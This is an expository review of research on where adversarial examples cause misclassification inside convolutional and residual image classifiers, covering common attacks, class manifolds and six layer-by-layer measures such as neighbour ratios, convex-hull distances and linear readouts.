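# Where Adversarial Misclassification Arises Inside Deep Convolutional and Residual Networks

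## Adversarial examples, network layers and class manifolds

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a trained neural network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks*, Bečková (2024) traces the discovery to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that changes almost invisible to a person could make a network misclassify an image, often with high confidence. Random noise of the same size rarely does this. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences and detectors, but most failed once someone designed a stronger attack.

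An image classifier computes its answer through a sequence of layers, so one can ask where in that sequence the answer goes wrong. This matters in practice because several detectors look for signs of tampering in the activations of a hidden layer, and they can only work if the error has left a trace by that layer.

### A classifier as a chain of layers

*A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes a layer as a function that takes one vector and returns another, and a network as a graph of such functions, which in the simplest case is a chain. The network receives an image as a list of pixel values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. A typical layer multiplies its input by learned weights, adds learned constants, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which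 replaces every negative number with zero.

The vector that a layer returns for an image is the layer's activation, or its representation of the image. The last hidden layer comes just before the output layer, which turns the last hidden activation into one score per class. These class scores are also called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

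Convolutional networks are the classic design for images. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input and records the dot product between the filter and the patch beneath it at each position. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, it can detect an edge or a texture wherever it occurs, and it needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Pooling layers then shrink the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, one or more fully connected layers classify the image.

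Adding more layers helped only up to a point, because very deep chains became hard to train and could end up less accurate than shallower ones. Kaiming He and colleagues got round this with the residual network, or ResNet. Its unit is the residual block, a group of two or three layers with a skip connection that carries a copy of the block's input past them and adds it to their result:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

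Here h(l) is the activation that enters block l, and f is the function that the block's layers compute. If a block has nothing useful to add, training can move its weights to zero so that the input passes through unchanged. This is much easier to learn than copying the input through several layers of weights. He and colleagues trained a 152-layer network this way and won the 2015 ImageNet competition, the main image recognition contest at the time.

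The skip connection also changes what "layer" means. An activation taken from the middle of a block feeds only the correction f, while the skip connection carries h(l) around it. The full representation exists again only where the two are added, so people who study residual networks layer by layer usually treat the block outputs as the layers (the 152-layer ResNet has 50 blocks). Applying the formula repeatedly gives the final activation as the first one plus the sum of all the corrections, so in principle one can ask how much each block contributed to a wrong answer. In practice the sum is only approximate, because the original design puts a ReLU after each addition and a linear map on the skip connection wherever the activation changes size.

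### Norms and attacks

Researchers use four norms to measure how small a perturbation δ is, where δ is the difference between the changed image and the original. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. An attack is an algorithm for finding δ. Fixed-budget attacks do as much damage as they can within a set perturbation size, and minimal-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.

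The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, is the simplest fixed-budget attack. It computes how each pixel value affects the network's loss (a number that grows as the correct class becomes less probable), then changes every value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed its success to many small changes adding up. For a neuron that takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, the attack can shift the sum by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and ε at 0.01, the shift is about 3, although no pixel value changes by more than a hundredth of its range.

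Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, repeats this in many small steps from a random starting point near the image. Whenever the result is further than ε from the image, PGD moves it back within that limit. The final change is usually close to ε in size because the method does not favor smaller changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared L2 length of the perturbation δ plus a penalty that applies until the wrong class has the highest score. With its confidence parameter at zero, the penalty ends at that point, so the attack tends to stop just across the boundary between classes. Raising the parameter produces a wider margin but requires a larger perturbation. The elastic-net attack adds an L1 term to the same objective, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels.

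Pixel-changing attacks minimise L0. One version alters a single pixel, found by an evolutionary search that needs only the network's output probabilities. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) describes another version, which picks the pixel to which the loss is most sensitive, tries different values for it, and moves on to the next pixel until the network misclassifies the image or fifty pixels have changed.

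Pócoš and colleagues ran one attack for each norm against the same three small networks. For their convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average perturbations, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, were:

| Attack | L0 (pixels changed) | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel-changing | 9.78 | 10.01 | 2.19 | 0.81 |
| Elastic-net | 66.34 | 1.97 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 428.98 | 3.85 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
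| PGD | 1,022.81 | 76.83 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

Each attack does best on its own norm. The PGD perturbation changes almost all of the 1,024 pixels and is about seven times as long in L2 as the Carlini-Wagner one, although the largest change to any pixel is nearly the same. The network might well represent the two kinds of perturbed image differently, so a finding about where adversarial examples go wrong may hold for only one kind.

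Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. For each training image, an attack searches within the perturbation budget for the version with the highest loss, and the network learns to minimise that loss. The search is repeated as the network changes. Madry and colleagues used PGD for this search. Networks trained this way resist the kind of perturbation they trained on but usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in 2019 that a network trained against L∞ perturbations remained surprisingly vulnerable to perturbations measured in other norms.

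### Class manifolds, and how much larger a network's classes are

The activations that a layer produces for all the training images of one class, such as cats, occupy a region called the class manifold at that layer. The term "manifold" suggests a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Researchers have only a finite number of points from this region, so they approximate it from the training points nearest to whatever they are studying.

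According to the manifold disentanglement hypothesis, the manifolds of different classes are heavily mixed in pixel space, and each layer pulls them further apart, until at the last hidden layer flat boundaries can separate them almost perfectly. Bečková reviews tests of this by her research group in Bratislava. One measured the error that t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data, makes when it maps the activations to two dimensions. The error fell from layer to layer on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers it rose over the first two or three layers before falling. In networks that classified pictures of clothing, the class averages moved apart towards the end of the network, while the spread within each class showed no clear trend. Most of these networks were small and fully connected. Among convolutional networks, the group found that deeper ones separated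 the CIFAR-10 classes better at the last hidden layer and were also more accurate. Late in training the separation can reach neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to a tight cluster around its mean.

Under this hypothesis, unperturbed images of cats and dogs still overlap in early layers, so finding a perturbed cat image near some dog images there is only weak evidence of an error.

Many adversarial examples fool networks because they lie off the manifold of real images, where the network has seen no training data, but others lie on the manifold. David Stutz and colleagues constructed examples of this second kind, and Justin Gilmer and colleagues did the same in an artificial problem whose two classes were concentric spheres. Gilmer's team trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on another 20 million, but they could still find points on the spheres that it misclassified.

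The set of inputs that a network assigns to a class is far larger than the region that real images of the class occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, whether or not they look like anything. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction.

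On CIFAR-10, the set of inputs that a standard residual network assigns to a class has an estimated dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The network is 94.78% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. The real images of a class have an estimated dimension of about 10, or about 20 by a second method that uses distances between neighbours. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the estimate for a ResNet-50 is above 130,000 out of 150,528, against roughly 20 for real images. A set that fills nearly every dimension lies close to almost any point, which is the proposed reason that a small change to any picture of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat. In a toy model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set drops from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises to the full 3,072, compared with about 512 between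 two random points.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, although even the best had a dimension of about 250. This correlation deserves some caution because the sampling stops as soon as the threshold is passed. If the region lies close to the starting noise, the samples are still nearly noise, which varies in every direction, so a short distance raises the measured dimension more or less automatically. The distances themselves look reliable, since starting from natural images instead of noise gave similar and slightly smaller values.

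This does not identify a particular layer, because the perceptual manifold depends on the whole network, from pixels to probabilities. It does mean that a network can assign an image to one class when the nearest real images belong to another. Pócoš and colleagues produced an extreme case, called rubbish examples, by adjusting random pixel patterns until the network assigned them to a chosen class with at least 95% confidence. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, these patterns stayed well apart from the test images on every layer.

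### Where an error shows and what causes it

Pócoš and colleagues consider three ways a network might come to misclassify an adversarial example. Its activation might drift gradually away from the manifold of the correct class. It might jump to the wrong class at some hidden layer. Or the hidden layers might process it more or less correctly, with the failure occurring only at the last layer. Plain distances cannot distinguish these possibilities, because activations differ in length between layers, and a distance between vectors of 256 numbers is not on the same scale as one between vectors of several thousand. The researchers therefore used counts of nearest neighbours and distances from convex hulls, which can be compared between layers.

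The third possibility, failure only at the last layer, can only mean that an image's activation in the last hidden layer has crossed a class boundary while most of the training images around it still belong to the correct class. The output layer is linear, so the difference between two class scores is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant. The boundaries between classes in that layer's activation space are therefore flat, and any misclassified image already has its activation on the wrong side of one.

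The layer where a misclassification becomes visible may not be the layer that causes it. Suppose a perturbation moves an image's activation after the first layer 1% of the way from its correct class to a wrong one, and each later layer enlarges this displacement by half, relative to the distance between the classes. After nine more layers the displacement is 38%, and the image is still closer to its correct class. After one more it is 58%, and the image is closer to the wrong class. A count of nearest neighbours by class could show an abrupt switch at that layer, even though every layer after the first enlarged the displacement by the same factor. Halving the displacement at the first layer would reduce the final displacement to 29%, which would prevent the error even though it appears only at the end of the network.

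Finding the cause therefore requires an intervention. In a network whose layers form a chain, restoring the original image's whole activation at any one layer would remove the error, because everything afterwards depends only on that activation. This intervention therefore can't show where the error arises. Changing how a single layer responds, or restoring only the correction that one residual block adds, comes closer to testing this.

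There are three competing views in the literature on where the error arises. In the first, it appears only in the last layers, and the activation stays close to the correct class until then. In the second, it builds up gradually as successive layers enlarge a displacement that was harmless at the start. In the third, the early layers cause it, and their response to the perturbation decides the outcome long before the wrong class becomes visible.

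## How a layer is tested for the class an input is closest to

All three views make claims about which class an adversarial example resembles at each layer. Researchers have tested such claims with six measures, each of which compares the example's activation with those of other images at the same layer. The measures can disagree about a single activation, even in an artificial layer with two neurons.

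Suppose the training set has four images. At the layer being tested, the two images of the correct class have activations (0, 0) and (4, 0), the two images of the predicted class have activations (2, 3) and (3, 3), and the adversarial example has activation (2, 1). This section uses these numbers to illustrate every measure except the credibility score, which combines several layers and has its own example. In the formulas, h(x) is the activation of image x at this layer, and ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector v.

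### Average distance to a class

The most direct method is to average the distances from the activation to the N images x₁ … x_N of a class c:

D(x, c) = (1/N) · Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

Pócoš and colleagues computed this for groups of three images: an original, its adversarial version, and a copy of the original with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation. For each image they took the average distance to the correct class, the predicted class, and the remaining classes together. The noisy copy is a control. If it moved towards the predicted class as much as the adversarial version, the size of the perturbation would be enough to explain the movement. Pócoš (2024) reports in *Robustness, attention and explainability of neural networks* that the noisy copies behaved almost exactly like the originals.

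In the two-neuron example, the average distance is 2.24 to the correct class and 2.12 to the predicted class, so the predicted class is slightly closer by this measure. But the centre of the correct class, at (2, 0), is 1 away, while the centre of the predicted class, at (2.5, 3), is 2.06 away. The two results differ because the average squared distance to a class equals the squared distance to its centre plus the spread of the class around that centre. This sum is 1 + 4 = 5 for the correct class and 4.25 + 0.25 = 4.5 for the predicted class. A widely spread class therefore has a large average distance even from a point near its centre.

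These distances are even harder to compare between layers. If two activations typically differ by 0.1 in each neuron, the distance between them is 1.6 in a layer of 256 neurons and 6.4 in a layer of 4,096. Dividing by the square root of the number of neurons corrects for this, but the scale of the activations is still arbitrary. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing the predictions, yet every distance in the first of the two layers becomes ten times as large. Distances may therefore not be comparable even between layers of the same size.

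Dividing the distance to one class by the distance to the other removes the unit, but distances between high-dimensional points still tend to become similar, a problem Pócoš also raises. Suppose the centres of two classes are 10 apart and each neuron varies independently within a class with variance 1. In a layer of n neurons, the average squared distance between two images is 2n if they share a class and 2n + 100 if they don't. With 100 neurons, these averages are 200 and 300, so an image is typically 22% farther from images of the other class than from images of its own. With 10,000 neurons, they are 20,000 and 20,100, and the difference in distance is only 0.25%, although a flat boundary could separate the classes equally well in both cases.

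Bečková's thesis uses a related quantity to measure how well a layer separates whole classes. It divides the mean squared distance of the images from their own class average by the mean squared distance of the class averages from the overall average, so a lower value means better separation. It does not give the position of an individual adversarial example. Her group used it on networks whose hidden layers all had 100 neurons, and left out their CIFAR-10 networks because the layer sizes varied.

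### Neighbour labels and the credibility score

One can also find the training images whose activations at a layer are nearest to the input's and read their labels, instead of measuring distances to a whole class. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) did this at every layer of a network in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* and combined the labels into one score.

The test first stores the activations of all training images at every layer. Then, at each layer, it finds the 75 training images whose activations are most similar to those of a new image. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, which ignores their lengths. Since an early layer can have tens of thousands of neurons, the search uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar vectors into the same bucket so that only a few candidates need an exact comparison.

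For each candidate class j, the next step is to count the neighbours that speak against it:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

Papernot and McDaniel call this the nonconformity of image x with class j. To judge whether a value is unusually high, they compute the same count for a set of held-out images with their true labels, 750 of them for the two digit datasets and 850 for a set of traffic signs with 43 classes. Each candidate class then gets an empirical p-value:

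p(x, j) = share of held-out images whose own nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

The method predicts the class with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

To see how this works, take a four-layer network and a picture of a cat that an attack has turned into a "dog" for the network. The numbers are invented:

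| Layer | Cat neighbours | Dog neighbours | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 65 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 125 | 30 |

Of the 300 neighbours, 155 have a label other than "cat" and 175 have a label other than "dog". If 15 of the 750 held-out images have a nonconformity of 155 or more, and 6 have 175 or more, the p-values are 0.02 for "cat" and 0.008 for "dog". The method correctly predicts "cat", with a credibility of 0.02 and a confidence of 0.992. High confidence only means that the second-place class has even less support than the predicted one. The low credibility reveals that something is wrong with the image, and credibility is the measure Papernot and McDaniel relied on.

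A larger nonconformity can never give a larger p-value, so the predicted class is the one with the most neighbours over all layers. The held-out images affect only how much trust the prediction gets. If every class has more neighbours against it than any held-out image had, all the p-values are zero and give no basis for choosing a class. On clean images, the method is about as accurate as the network alone, with 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs.

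If new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, at most roughly 5% of ordinary images should get a credibility of 0.05 or less, so a detector with that threshold has a known false alarm rate. There is no similar guarantee for how many adversarial examples it will catch, since an attacker can choose them freely.

Papernot and McDaniel tested credibility on images unlike the network's training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6% on pictures of letters and the highest softmax probability averaged 33%. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9% and 31%. For a network trained on house numbers, they were 15% and 52% on CIFAR-10 photographs, and 18% and 33% on rotated house numbers. This comparison somewhat favors credibility, because with ten classes the highest softmax probability cannot be below 10%, while a p-value can be zero.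 Still, ordinary images should have an average credibility of around one half or more, so averages of 6% to 18% are low.

Credibility was below 0.5 for most adversarial traffic signs, whereas the softmax probability of the wrong class was often above 0.9 under two fixed-budget attacks. A good share of ordinary images can also fall below 0.5, which weakens this evidence. Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images with high credibility for a class other than their label, and found several that were mislabelled, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9.

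Credibility is poorly suited to locating an error because it adds up the neighbours of all layers. Two images with the same credibility may have their conflicting labels in different layers. Every layer also has the same weight, so in a deep network many early layers can outweigh a few late ones. The counts for individual layers, like the rows in the table above, are more informative here than the total.

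Papernot and McDaniel justify the method by arguing that a misclassified image starts in its correct class and ends up in the wrong one, so some layer must have moved it closer to the wrong class. This assumes that an image's neighbours show which class it is closest to, both at the input and at the output. But for small colour photographs, the nearest images in pixel space often belong to other classes, so an image may not start among neighbours of its own class. The output layer can also assign an activation to one class when most of that activation's neighbours belong to another.

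### The neighbour ratio

Pócoš and colleagues turned the neighbour labels into a number for each layer that they could follow through a network. They took a group of adversarial examples with the same correct class o and the same predicted class p, and searched only the training images of these two classes. Of the k nearest, k_o belong to the correct class, and the score is

k_o / k

averaged over the group. The ratio is 1 if all the neighbours belong to the correct class and 0 if they all belong to the predicted class. Since it counts images and reports no distances, it has the same range in a layer of 128 neurons as in one of several thousand. Pócoš's thesis restates it as the "class–alignment score" and calls 0.5, where the two classes have equally many neighbours, the "breaking point".

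A ratio of 0.5 is also expected by chance where the two classes are completely mixed, provided the training set has equally many images of each. If one class had twice as many, chance would give 0.67 or 0.33, depending on which class is larger. In the two-neuron example, the ratio for k = 1 is 0 because the nearest neighbour, at a distance of 2.00, belongs to the predicted class, while both images of the correct class are 2.24 away. For k = 4, the ratio is 0.5 wherever the activation is, because the four neighbours are the whole training set.

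Restricting the ratio to two classes makes it easy to read but hides the other eight. Suppose the 75 nearest training images to an attacked cat are 60 deer, 10 cats and 5 dogs, and the network's final answer is "dog". With k = 15, the ratio considers only the cats and dogs and comes to 10/15, or 0.67. This suggests that the activation is still mostly among cats, although most of its neighbors are deer. Counting all the labels, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does, would show this.

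Averaging over the group can also hide how individual examples behave. An average of 0.5 could mean that every example has a mixed neighbourhood, or that half of them are entirely among the correct class and half entirely among the wrong one. If 100 adversarial examples each jump from 1 to 0 at a single layer, with ten jumping at each of ten successive layers, the average falls in a straight line. A plot of it would look like gradual drift, although no single example drifted. Telling these cases apart requires the curves of individual examples.

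Pócoš and colleagues picked class pairs that occurred about 100 times among the adversarial examples, so that they had enough examples for every attack. These tend to be classes that the network represents similarly, such as handwritten 4s misclassified as 9s. Since similar classes already overlap in early layers, a ratio of 0.7 there means little without the ratio for the original images.

### Distance to a convex hull

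Counting neighbours leaves out how they are arranged. In the two-neuron example, the activation at (2, 1) lies just above the midpoint between the two images of the correct class, at (0, 0) and (4, 0). If images of that class can vary continuously from one to the other, the activation is close to the class even though it is not especially close to either image.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. Pócoš and colleagues approximate a class manifold by the convex hull of the k nearest training activations h₁ … h_k from that class, and look for the closest point in it:

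minimise ‖(w₁h₁ + … + w_k h_k) − h(x)‖ over the weights, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_k = 1

This is a convex problem, so any minimum a solver finds is the global one. For the correct class in the example, equal weights of ½ give the point (2, 0), at a distance of 1. For the predicted class, the closest point on the segment from (2, 3) to (3, 3) is (2, 3), at a distance of 2. By convex-hull distance, the input is therefore half as far from the correct class as from the predicted class, even though its single nearest neighbour belongs to the predicted class.

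The better answer depends on whether the class fills the space between its images. The hull includes (2, 0) although no training image has an activation there, and it would include that point even if an image of a different class had its activation there. When a class forms separate clusters in a layer, its hull can cover the empty space between them. Using only the class's k nearest images reduces this risk, but the result then depends on k, because adding neighbours can only enlarge the hull and bring it closer to the input.

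A convex-hull distance still has the unit of its layer, so it can't be followed from layer to layer directly. The researchers' solution is to carry the weights back to the images:

1. At the layer in question, find the k training activations nearest to the adversarial one, whatever their class.
2. Solve the minimisation for these neighbours and keep only the weights.
3. Take the training images behind the activations and average them pixel by pixel with those weights, which gives one blended image.
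4. Measure the convex-hull distance in pixel space from the blended image to its nearest training images of the correct class, and then do the same for the predicted class.

The two final distances are in pixel units at every layer. Bečková calls them proximity scores, and her thesis presents the procedure as two algorithms. "Project" finds the neighbours and weights, and "Compute proximity" applies "Project" three times, once to the activation and once for each class in pixel space. The two methods of the 2022 paper appear in separate theses, the neighbour ratio in Pócoš's and the convex hull in Bečková's. She reports that the two methods gave consistent results on the same adversarial examples. This is some reassurance, though both begin with a search for nearest neighbours and would share any fault in it.

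The blended image reflects the classes of the neighbours it is made from. If every neighbour with nonzero weight is a cat, the blend is an average of cat images and lies in their hull, so its distance to the cat class should be close to zero, assuming the pixel search finds the same cats again. As the blend includes more dogs, its distance to the cat hull should grow.

However, step 2 discards the distance between the activation and the hull. An activation far from those of all the training images gets weights and a blended image just as one among them does, so the test would not reveal whether a network pushed adversarial examples into empty regions of a layer. The blended image also would not generally produce the activation. Because the layers are nonlinear, running the average of three images through the network generally gives a different result from averaging their three activations.

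Pixel averages represent classes poorly. The average of a white car on a dark road and a dark car on snow is mostly grey. Handwritten digits survive averaging better because they are centred and the same size. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, found a similar difference when they trained an image generator to place its pictures close to real ones in pixel space. On handwritten digits, this produced realistic but unusually smooth images, possibly because the generator did best by producing images that fell between two training examples. It did not work on CIFAR-10, and they thought the most likely reason was that Euclidean distance between pixels does not capture what an image shows. The convex-hull scores for CIFAR-10 networks depend on this kind of distance, so they are less trustworthy than the scores for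 digits.

Blending also smooths images, so an average of ten has less contrast than an average of two, and this alone changes its distance to any hull. If the weights are spread over more images at some layers than at others, the proximity scores will change between those layers even if the mixture of classes stays the same.

The weights are not always unique. In the two-neuron example, giving a third each to (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3) reproduces the activation (2, 1), but so does giving 5/12 to (0, 0), 1/4 to (4, 0) and 1/3 to (3, 3), which is a different set of images. This can happen whenever there are too many neighbours for the number of neurons to determine the weights, so it is mainly a risk in small layers. Both solutions put two thirds of the weight on the correct class. One could report that share instead, which would lie between 0 and 1 at every layer and would not require going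 through pixels.

### Soft nearest-neighbour loss

The measures so far place one activation relative to the classes. Entanglement is a property of whole groups, and Frosst and colleagues measure it with the soft nearest-neighbour loss. Imagine picking a random neighbour for each point in a batch, with closer points more likely to be picked. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour has the same label:

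loss = −(1/b) · Σᵢ log(Sᵢ / Aᵢ)

Here b is the number of points in the batch. Aᵢ is the sum of exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / T) over all other points j in the batch, and Sᵢ is the same sum over only those with the same label as point i. The loss is near zero if every point is surrounded by points with its own label, and high if points with different labels are mixed together.

At a low temperature T, only the nearest points count in the comparison, while at a high temperature distant points count almost as much as near ones. Suppose the activation in the two-neuron example is labelled with the correct class. At T = 1, the probability of picking a neighbour from the correct class is 2/(3 + e), or 0.35. At T = 0.1 it is about 0.0001, because nearly all the weight falls on the nearest point. At T = 100 it is 0.499, close to the unweighted share of two points out of four, and it stays below a half at every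 temperature.

Frosst and colleagues avoid choosing a temperature by taking the lowest loss over all temperatures, which they find by gradient descent. This minimum does not depend on the scale of the activations, because if all the distances in a layer double, a temperature four times as high gives the same loss as before. The minimum also has a ceiling, because at very high temperatures each point's neighbour is drawn almost at random from the whole batch. The ceiling is about log 2, or 0.69, for two groups of equal size and about 2.30 for ten equal classes, but only 0.33 with one adversarial example for every nine ordinary images. A loss of 0.3 would therefore mean near-complete mixing in that last case but clear separation in a batch of ten equal classes, so comparing two values requires knowing the group sizes.

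What the loss measures depends on how the points are labelled. Frosst and colleagues labelled them by class. Pócoš and colleagues used the same formula with two labels, adversarial (or rubbish) and test set, so a high loss meant that the malicious inputs were mixed in with ordinary test images. It didn't measure which class those test images belonged to, so adversarial cats among the cat images and adversarial cats among the dog images would both count as entangled. The result matters for detectors that look for unusual activations, but a high value doesn't show which of the three views is right. Pócoš and colleagues also had to leave out their CIFAR-10 network because the large distances in its high-dimensional layers made the search for the best temperature unstable.

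Frosst and colleagues used the loss with class labels to follow the last block of a residual network during training on CIFAR-10, and their result affects every neighbour-based test. The entanglement of the classes fell steadily only at the block's output. In the layers before it, entanglement dropped sharply and then rose again as training went on, which they attributed to the layers learning features that several classes share. When they rewarded networks during training for mixing the classes in the hidden layers, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over 100 runs rose slightly, from 89.71% to 89.90%.

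A hidden layer can therefore serve the network well without grouping images by class. Classes can overlap in middle layers as well as early ones, so a neighbour test in either is informative only when compared with the result for clean images.

Frosst and colleagues point out that the loss can be low even when a class is split into several widely separated clusters, provided each cluster contains a single class. This is harmless for neighbour counts, which depend only on the activations near a given one, but convex hulls and class averages are most misleading in this case.

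### Readouts trained on each layer

A readout, or probe, is a small classifier that takes one layer's activation as its input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version to study what the layers of a network contain, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier as the layers got deeper.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, applied readouts to adversarial examples. They took a ResNet-152 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Then they froze its weights, flattened each layer's activation into one long vector, and trained a separate linear layer on each:

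scores = W · h(x) + b

W is a matrix with one row per class, and b is a vector of constants. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the network's own output layer. Each readout was trained for one pass through the data. Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked the complete network with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. At each layer, they recorded how often the readout was still correct and the average probabilities it gave to the correct class and the attack's target class.

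In the two-neuron example, the linear boundary with the widest margin is the horizontal line at height 1.5. The activation (2, 1) lies below it, on the side of the correct class. This agrees with the convex hull but not with the average distance, the nearest neighbour or the soft nearest-neighbour loss. Those three depend on distances to individual images, and the images of the correct class are far to the left and right. A linear readout can learn to ignore the horizontal direction because it doesn't help to tell the classes apart. By ignoring such directions, a readout can also work well in the 10,000-neuron layer described earlier, where the distances to the two classes differ by a quarter of a percent.

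This strength makes readouts hard to interpret. A readout responds only to movement along the directions in its own weights, so it could still give the correct class after a perturbation shifts an activation a long way in another direction that the next layers amplify. A correct readout shows that a linear classifier can recover the correct class from the layer, but the network's later layers may rely on other information.

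A readout's accuracy also depends on the attack. A perturbation computed against the output layer need not move an activation along the weights of a readout that the attacker did not know about. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan aimed the attack at a readout, its accuracy dropped to zero. A correct readout is therefore evidence about how one particular perturbation affected the layer, but not about how well the layer would withstand others.

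Readouts on early layers are less accurate even on clean images, so each readout's accuracy under attack has to be compared with its own clean accuracy. Early readouts can also have so many weights that they fit accidental patterns in the training set. The first convolution of a ResNet-152 produces 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 numbers for an image 224 pixels wide, so a ten-class readout on it would have about 8 million weights to learn from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's layer-by-layer curves come from only 128 attacked images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

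Accuracy rises with depth because the class becomes easier for a linear classifier to read, not because later layers contain more information about the image. In a chain of layers, each one computes its activation from the one before, so it can't add information about the input. A readout that fails at an early layer may just be too simple. A more powerful one might succeed, but it would be doing more of the network's computation itself.

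A layer can also be tested without training. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a method that assigns an image at each layer of a ResNet-20 to the class with the most similar features. The method's accuracy was above 35% at layers 2, 3 and 4, and the best weighted combination of these three layers reached 44.17% on the detected examples. This is too low to rely on the class assigned to any one image, but a fall in accuracy over many images could still be informative.

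The table lists the six measures with the weakness that matters most for finding where an error arises.

| Measure | What it measures | What it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance | Mean distance from an activation to the images of each class | Activations of a sample of images from each class | The unit changes from layer to layer, and widely spread classes seem far away |
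| Neighbour labels and credibility | How rare it is for an ordinary image to have so little support from its neighbours | Stored training activations at every layer and a held-out labelled set | One total for the whole network, which hides the layer where the labels conflict |
| Neighbour ratio | The correct class's share of the k nearest images from two classes | Many adversarial examples with the same correct and predicted class | Ignores all other classes |
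| Convex-hull distance | Distance to the closest weighted average of a class's nearby images | An optimisation for each input, layer and class | Fills gaps between images, and comparing layers requires averaging pixels |
| Soft nearest-neighbour loss | How mixed two or more labelled groups are | A batch with known group sizes and a search over temperatures | With the labels "adversarial" and "test set", contains nothing about class |
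| Readout | Class probabilities from a classifier trained on one layer | Training a classifier for every layer | Misses movement outside its own weights and may use information that the network ignores |

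## The view that the error appears only in the last layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan explain this view with a picture of a car that an attack has changed so that a network classifies it as a tortoise. Earlier research on visualising what neurons respond to suggests that convolutional networks recognise objects in stages, from edges to textures and patterns and then to parts and whole objects. In the middle layers, the changed picture might therefore activate neurons for shell patterns and legs, as a tortoise would, or neurons for wheels and doors, as a car would, or it might do neither. They concluded that the middle layers respond much as they do to a car, and that the wrong class becomes visible only in the very last layers.

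If this view is right, the middle layers of an ordinary network still contain the correct answer when the output is wrong. Disagreement between those layers and the output would be a sign of an attack. One might even recover the correct class from them, though Fort and Lakshminarayanan consider this harder than detecting the attack.

People who hold this view differ on which layers they mean. In a narrow version, the activation of an adversarial example is still closer to the correct class at the last hidden layer, and the error appears only at the output layer. In a broader version, the activation moves to the wrong class, but only in the last few hidden layers.

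### Three small networks and four attacks

Pócoš and colleagues provide the main evidence for the narrow version. They trained three networks, two of them on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits:

| Network | Hidden layers | Images | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Two layers of 128 neurons | MNIST | 98.0% |
| Convolutional | Two convolutional layers of 16 filters, each with max-pooling | MNIST | 98.9% |
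| Deeper convolutional | Three blocks in the style of VGG, an older image classifier, then a layer of 256 neurons | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% |

They avoided state-of-the-art designs on purpose, so that fewer other factors would influence the activations. None of the three networks has skip connections.

They attacked each network with the pixel-changing, elastic-net, Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks. All four were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. They report about 12,000 adversarial examples for each attack type and network, although this may be the total for all the attacks on a network. Ten classes give 90 possible pairs of correct and predicted class, so 12,000 examples from one attack would average about 133 per pair, yet the researchers treated pairs with about 100 examples as frequent.

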